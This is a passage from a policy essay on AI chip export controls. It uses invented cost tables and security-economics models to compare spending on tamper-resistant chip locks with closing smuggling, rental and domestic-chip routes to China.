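A dormant control also makes a chip harder to sell. Chinese officials already suspect back doors in Nvidia's chips, and a feature that a foreign government can activate later would give Chinese buyers a real reason to prefer Huawei. Anyone who steals the keys that authorise updates could also turn off the adjustable lock on many chips at once.

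Many of the events that raise the ceiling are the defender's own decisions. The US government chose when to restrict renting, and it could in principle arrange for stronger locks before it closes another route. The option is more valuable against changes that the US government does not control, such as a decision by the Chinese government to block H200 imports.

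## How should money be divided between hardening chips and closing other routes?

A defender can spend money on hardening chips or on making smuggling, renting and the other alternatives more expensive. If an attacker takes the cheapest route, the effect of spending on one route depends on what the others cost.

### Why barriers work better together

Suppose it costs $50,000 to buy a governed chip and defeat its lock, $60,000 to rent equivalent compute, and $90,000 to get it from Chinese-made chips. All three prices are invented. The defender is considering a lock that would cost $40,000 more to defeat, and controls that would add $30,000 to the price of renting.

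| Defender's choice | Breaking a governed chip | Renting | Chinese chips | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $50,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Stronger lock only | $90,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Controls on renting only | $50,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The stronger lock alone raises the attacker's cost by $10,000, and the controls on renting alone don't raise it at all. Together they raise it by $40,000. Economists call such measures complements because each is worth more when the other is in place.

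A committee that judged the two proposals separately would reject the controls on renting and approve only the first $10,000 of hardening. At that point both routes would cost $60,000, and neither proposal would have any further effect by itself.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the defender must spend $300 million for each $10,000 added to the tampering cost (T) and $100 million for each $10,000 added to the cost of renting. The stronger lock then costs $1.2 billion, and $900 million of that is wasted as long as renting costs $60,000. Spending another $300 million to raise the cost of renting to $90,000 makes the $900 million useful. To push the attacker's cost above $90,000, the defender would also have to make Chinese chips more expensive, for example by cutting off more of the foreign memory they use.

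Some measures affect more than one route. Better protection for the keys that ping-based location checks rely on could strengthen an operating lock and also make smuggling riskier. A lock that deters Chinese customers, however, sends more business to Huawei, which could eventually make Chinese chips cheaper or better.

### The weakest link

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) studies how people's separate contributions combine into a shared good. Economists had usually assumed that the contributions are added together. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the level of the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. People tend to contribute too little to shared goods, and Hirshleifer found this problem worse under the best-shot rule but much milder under the weakest-link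 rule, where someone who neglects a link cannot rely on the others to make up for it.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the same three cases to the reliability of systems that depend on many people's efforts. How hard each person works depends on their own benefits and costs, what the others do, and how effort affects the outcome.

Chip controls also depend on many parties. Nvidia, server makers, cloud companies and the governments of Singapore and Malaysia can each make some routes harder to use. But Hirshleifer's encouraging result holds only if the contributors share the benefit. A Malaysian cloud company that checks its Chinese customers strictly loses income, while most of the benefit goes to the United States. The party with the least to gain may therefore determine how strong the whole system is. Washington can change that by paying such companies or,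 as the November rule on renting does, by threatening their supply of chips.

In a short version of their 2009 paper *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) considered one defender facing a strategic attacker. The defender knows the cost of blocking each of several threats but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender then sees the attack and can block it before the next round.

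In their numerical example, an asset worth $1 million faces 25 threats. A successful attack causes a loss of $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost $15,000, and each successive attack is expected to cost $1,000 more than the one before.

| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | Defences if the defender has only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
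|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), a defender who can adapt starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks than a defender with only one chance to buy protection, but gets a 53% return on security spending instead of 31%. The return is higher because the adaptive defender waits to see where attackers go and avoids paying for protection that nobody would have tested. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance does best to buy no protection.

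Attackers switched in this way when British banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud without a physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast.

The model partly fits chips, because buyers look for the cheapest route and know black-market prices better than officials do, and nobody has measured T for a hardened lock. It fits less well in assuming that the defender sees each attack and can respond by the next round. Epoch AI assumes in its central case that only a quarter of diverted compute has come to light, and although the government can change a rule on renting in months, a new circuit takes years to reach the market. An attack in the example also costs the defender only 2.5% of the asset's value, whereas a rival that trains a dangerous model keeps it.

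The advice to fix the weakest point and adapt therefore suits export rules, inspections and cloud checks better than hardware. A designer who must decide on a chip's physical protection years ahead is more like the defender with only one chance. Böhme and Moore also found that when defences require a large upfront investment, even a defender who can adapt should build more of them early, provided uncertainty is moderate. Their model includes only the defender's own losses, and they accept that governments may need to require more protection to protect others.

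### When the attacker uses several routes at once

Different buyers have access to different routes, and each route becomes more expensive as buyers try to get more from it. ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports, smuggling, domestic chips and rented computers abroad each supply between 16% and 36% of China's compute. If one of these routes were cheapest for everybody and had unlimited supply, nobody would use the others. Even smuggling takes several forms, and Kondi traced purchases by universities separately from shipments through Southeast Asia.

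A combined supply curve allows for this. For each price, an analyst adds up the chips that every route can provide at or below that price. Suppose an attacker can get and break 10,000 governed chips for $50,000 each, and another 10,000 for every further $10,000 it will pay per chip. Renting follows the same pattern starting at $60,000, and Chinese chips starting at $90,000. The table uses these invented figures to show the total number of equivalent chips available.

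| Highest price the attacker will pay | T = $5,000 | T = $15,000 | T = $45,000 | T = $5,000, rents up $30,000 | T = $45,000, rents up $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| $60,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| $70,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| $80,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| $90,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |

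With a landed cost of $45,000, the simple hardening ceiling is still $15,000, because renting starts at $60,000. But that ceiling applies only to the attacker's first chips. If the attacker will pay up to $80,000 a chip, the last chips cost $80,000 by any route, so hardening continues to reduce the attacker's compute until T reaches about $35,000. Raising T from $15,000 to $45,000 cuts the number of chips this attacker gets from 60,000 to 30,000.

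The effect of each barrier no longer depends on the other, even though both face the same attacker. The stronger lock removes 40,000 chips and the controls on renting remove 30,000, so together they remove 70,000.

For an attacker who needs a fixed number of chips, the barriers are still complements. If each batch sells at its own price, 30,000 chips cost $1.7 billion without either measure. The stronger lock alone adds $400 million and the controls on renting alone add $100 million, but together they add $1 billion.

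Nobody has published supply curves for the real routes. Black-market prices for B300 servers rose roughly fivefold within a year, which suggests that smugglers could not easily bring in more of them. If every route is that hard to expand, hardening chips above the simple ceiling is worth much more than if one large route, such as Hong Kong's stock of H200s, were open at a steady price.

### The H20 ban as a test

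In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export H20 chips to China, which unintentionally tested whether buyers move to the next route when one closes. If they do, smuggling should have increased.

The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China over three months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The newspaper based this finding on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient.

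The quantities make it plausible that smuggled chips replaced H20s. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s since 2024, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. If they bought at a steady rate for 15 months, they imported $3.6 billion worth, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, every three months. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, which also equal about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips therefore had roughly the same total processing rate as the H20s that buyers could no longer import. They were a much poorer replacement for running models, because 24,000 chips took the place of around 300,000 H20s with plenty of memory.

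However, the $1 billion does not show that smuggling rose. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers had already brought in about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban. That figure includes an allowance for undetected smuggling, whereas the newspaper's is a minimum, so the two aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI does estimate that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. But it raised the upper limit on a dealer's yearly sales from 12,000 chips to 40,000 for the months of the ban to accommodate the newspaper's report, so its quarterly estimates are not independent evidence of a jump.

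Nvidia's newer B200 chips also reached the black market at about the same time, with Chinese distributors starting to sell them in May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The B200 is far more powerful than the H20 and much better for training, so many buyers might have wanted it even if H20s had remained legal. Part of the $1 billion may also come from the alleged Supermicro scheme, which prosecutors say sent $510 million of servers to China in April and May. If so, one large operation accounts for up to half of the apparent response.

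The end of the ban is also hard to interpret. Washington agreed in mid-July to allow H20 sales again, and Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips then seemed to fall, as it would if buyers were switching to legal ones. But the first export licences came only later, according to heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*, so an immediate fall would reflect buyers waiting for legal chips rather than receiving them. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia about the H20 on 31 July, and the next day the *People's Daily* asked how it could trust the company, according to Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* (2025). Beijing later restricted imports of the chip. If buyers switch in both directions, smuggling should have recovered after that, but Epoch AI considers it unclear whether it did.

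The episode is therefore consistent with switching, but it is weak evidence for it. Weekly black-market prices and sales for one chip model, from before the ban until after Beijing's restrictions, would be a much better test.

### What hardening costs the defender

Designers and honest users pay for hardening on every chip, but attackers only have to pay to defeat it on the chips they get. Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers might tolerate cost increases from 1% to 20%, but nobody knows whether a hardened design would stay within that range.

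The next table applies those percentages to one million chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of a B300. It assumes that 3% of the chips would reach unauthorised users, because Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

| Increase in cost | Bill for one million chips | Bill per chip reaching an unauthorised user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 million | $13,000 |
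| 2% | $800 million | $27,000 |
| 5% | $2 billion | $67,000 |
| 20% | $8 billion | $267,000 |

Even at 1%, the defender's side spends $13,000 for each chip on which, under the simple ceiling, it can impose at most an extra $10,000 on attackers. Hardening is therefore a poor way to make attackers spend money. It can still be worthwhile, because its purpose is to deny them compute, and keeping a chip from a dangerous user may be worth far more than $13,000.

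A government could reduce the cost by requiring locks only on chips for higher-risk countries. If those countries bought 300,000 of the million and all the smuggled chips came from there, a 1% increase would cost $120 million, or $4,000 per smuggled chip. But the manufacturer would then also make a version without locks, which smugglers would try to get.

Parts are only one component of the cost. The following bill for a million chips is invented throughout, apart from the $40,000 price.

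| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and testing | One-off | $200 million |
| Extra parts and assembly | $300 per chip | $300 million |
| Lower performance | 1% less work per chip | $400 million |
| False alarms | 2,500 chips disabled over five years | $100 million |
| Lost sales | 1% fewer chips sold, at a 60% margin | $240 million |
| **Total** | | **$1.24 billion** |

Excluding the lost sales, the cost is $1 billion, or 2.5%, which is between the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guessed for typical cases and their 5% for a regulation. A 1% loss of performance costs more than all the extra parts. If the manufacturer passed on the cost of parts, lawful users would pay most of it, since they own 97% of the chips in this example. They would also lose the work a disabled chip was doing, which may be worth more than the chip.

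Lost sales are the hardest item to predict. According to Transformer, Nvidia fears losing foreign customers' trust and market share if its chips are tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups have called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "burdensome". But rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that security features could help American companies keep foreign markets by giving Washington a reason to allow exports it would otherwise block. In countries where this worked, the features would increase sales. The proposal excludes China and Russia because the risk of tampering there is too high.

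The companies that could best estimate these costs have an interest in the answer. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Foster, Nvidia told him privately that location checks were feasible but never put this in writing. Independent engineers would have to examine a design before anyone could rely on a cost estimate for it.

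### What the same money would buy elsewhere

The government spends little on enforcement compared with what hardening might cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a total budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS put BIS's budget for enforcing export controls at $55 million, less than half of the $140 million that smugglers probably made from just three reported cases.

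The table shows what $400 million, the bill for a 1% cost increase on a million chips, could pay for instead.

| Alternative use of $400 million | Unit cost | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's enforcement work | $55 million a year | 7 years |
| Servers for location checks | $12.5 million a year (the top of IAPS's later range) | 32 years |
| On-site inspections | $20,000 each (invented) | 20,000 |
| Investigations into who owns a cloud customer | $10,000 each (invented) | 40,000 |

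Even if an inspection cost five times as much, $400 million would pay for 4,000 of them. But the government may be unable to use extra money quickly. Avellar reports that the administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and thinks even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. BIS also has outdated technology, and its inspectors need permission to work abroad. Avellar suggests that private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

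Enforcement could recover some of its costs. CNAS thinks that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. It also recommends rewarding whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crime. That programme had paid out $2.2 billion since 2011, from penalties that CNAS puts at $7 billion to $22 billion. A similar programme for chip smuggling might recover less, because a shell company that has disappeared cannot pay a fine, but informants could still help officials stop later shipments.

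These alternatives protect different routes. Inspections and location checks make smuggling riskier, but only checks on customers do much about renting.

Chinese-made chips need different controls. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Better checks on TSMC's customers might have prevented this, but locks on Nvidia chips could not have.

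To compare measures that affect different routes, a defender can calculate:

cost per chip denied = cost of the measure / fall in the number of chips the attacker gets

In the supply example, the $1.2 billion lock denies 40,000 chips to an attacker who will pay up to $80,000 per chip, at a cost of $30,000 per chip denied. Controls on renting cost $300 million and deny 30,000 chips, or $10,000 each, so the defender should control renting first. When each route had a single price and unlimited supply, the same controls achieved nothing by themselves. Evidence about how much compute each route can supply therefore affects the order of spending as well as the amount.

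After each step, the defender has to recalculate and should consider packages of measures as well as individual ones. The defender should stop spending when denying the next chip, or the next batch of chips, costs more than the defender thinks it is worth.

### Harden early or close the cheap routes first?

The main argument for starting with hardening is that it takes a long time. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may still be using the same hardware for AI after that. A government that waits until the other routes are closed will have to wait years more for hardened chips, while the number of unhardened chips keeps growing.

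Early security work also gives the defender information. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security spending before a product's release. In its model, this spending reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs. Testing a chip before manufacture has a further advantage because engineers can still change the circuits.

Hardware is also harder to reverse than policy. The US government agreed to lift the H20 ban after three months, and by August 2025 it was allowing Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) described this as turning export controls into something like a bargaining chip. Money spent on closing a route is wasted if the next negotiation reopens it. A lock stays in the chip, although the government that controls its licences could still relax the rules.

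The case for closing cheap routes first is that attackers are using them now. No hardened lock is on sale, so hardening cannot yet raise the price of a smuggled or rented chip. Officials can extend or withdraw a cloud check within months, and can use rents and black-market prices to estimate how buyers respond. Anyone designing a lock today has to forecast those prices for the next decade. If Chinese chips become plentiful in the meantime, much of the money spent on the lock may be wasted.

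Most of the money for hardening doesn't have to be spent at the start, however. In the invented bill, engineering and testing account for $200 million of the $1.24 billion, or 16%, and the rest is due only when factories make the chips. A defender could therefore pay for the design while spending most of its current budget on controlling rental and smuggling, then decide on production once it knows how well those controls have worked. If the other routes were still cheap, it could cancel production and lose $200 million. Suppose that having the lock ready several years sooner would be worth $1 billion once those routes had closed, which is also an invented figure. The early design would then be worth its cost if the chance of needing it was above 20%.
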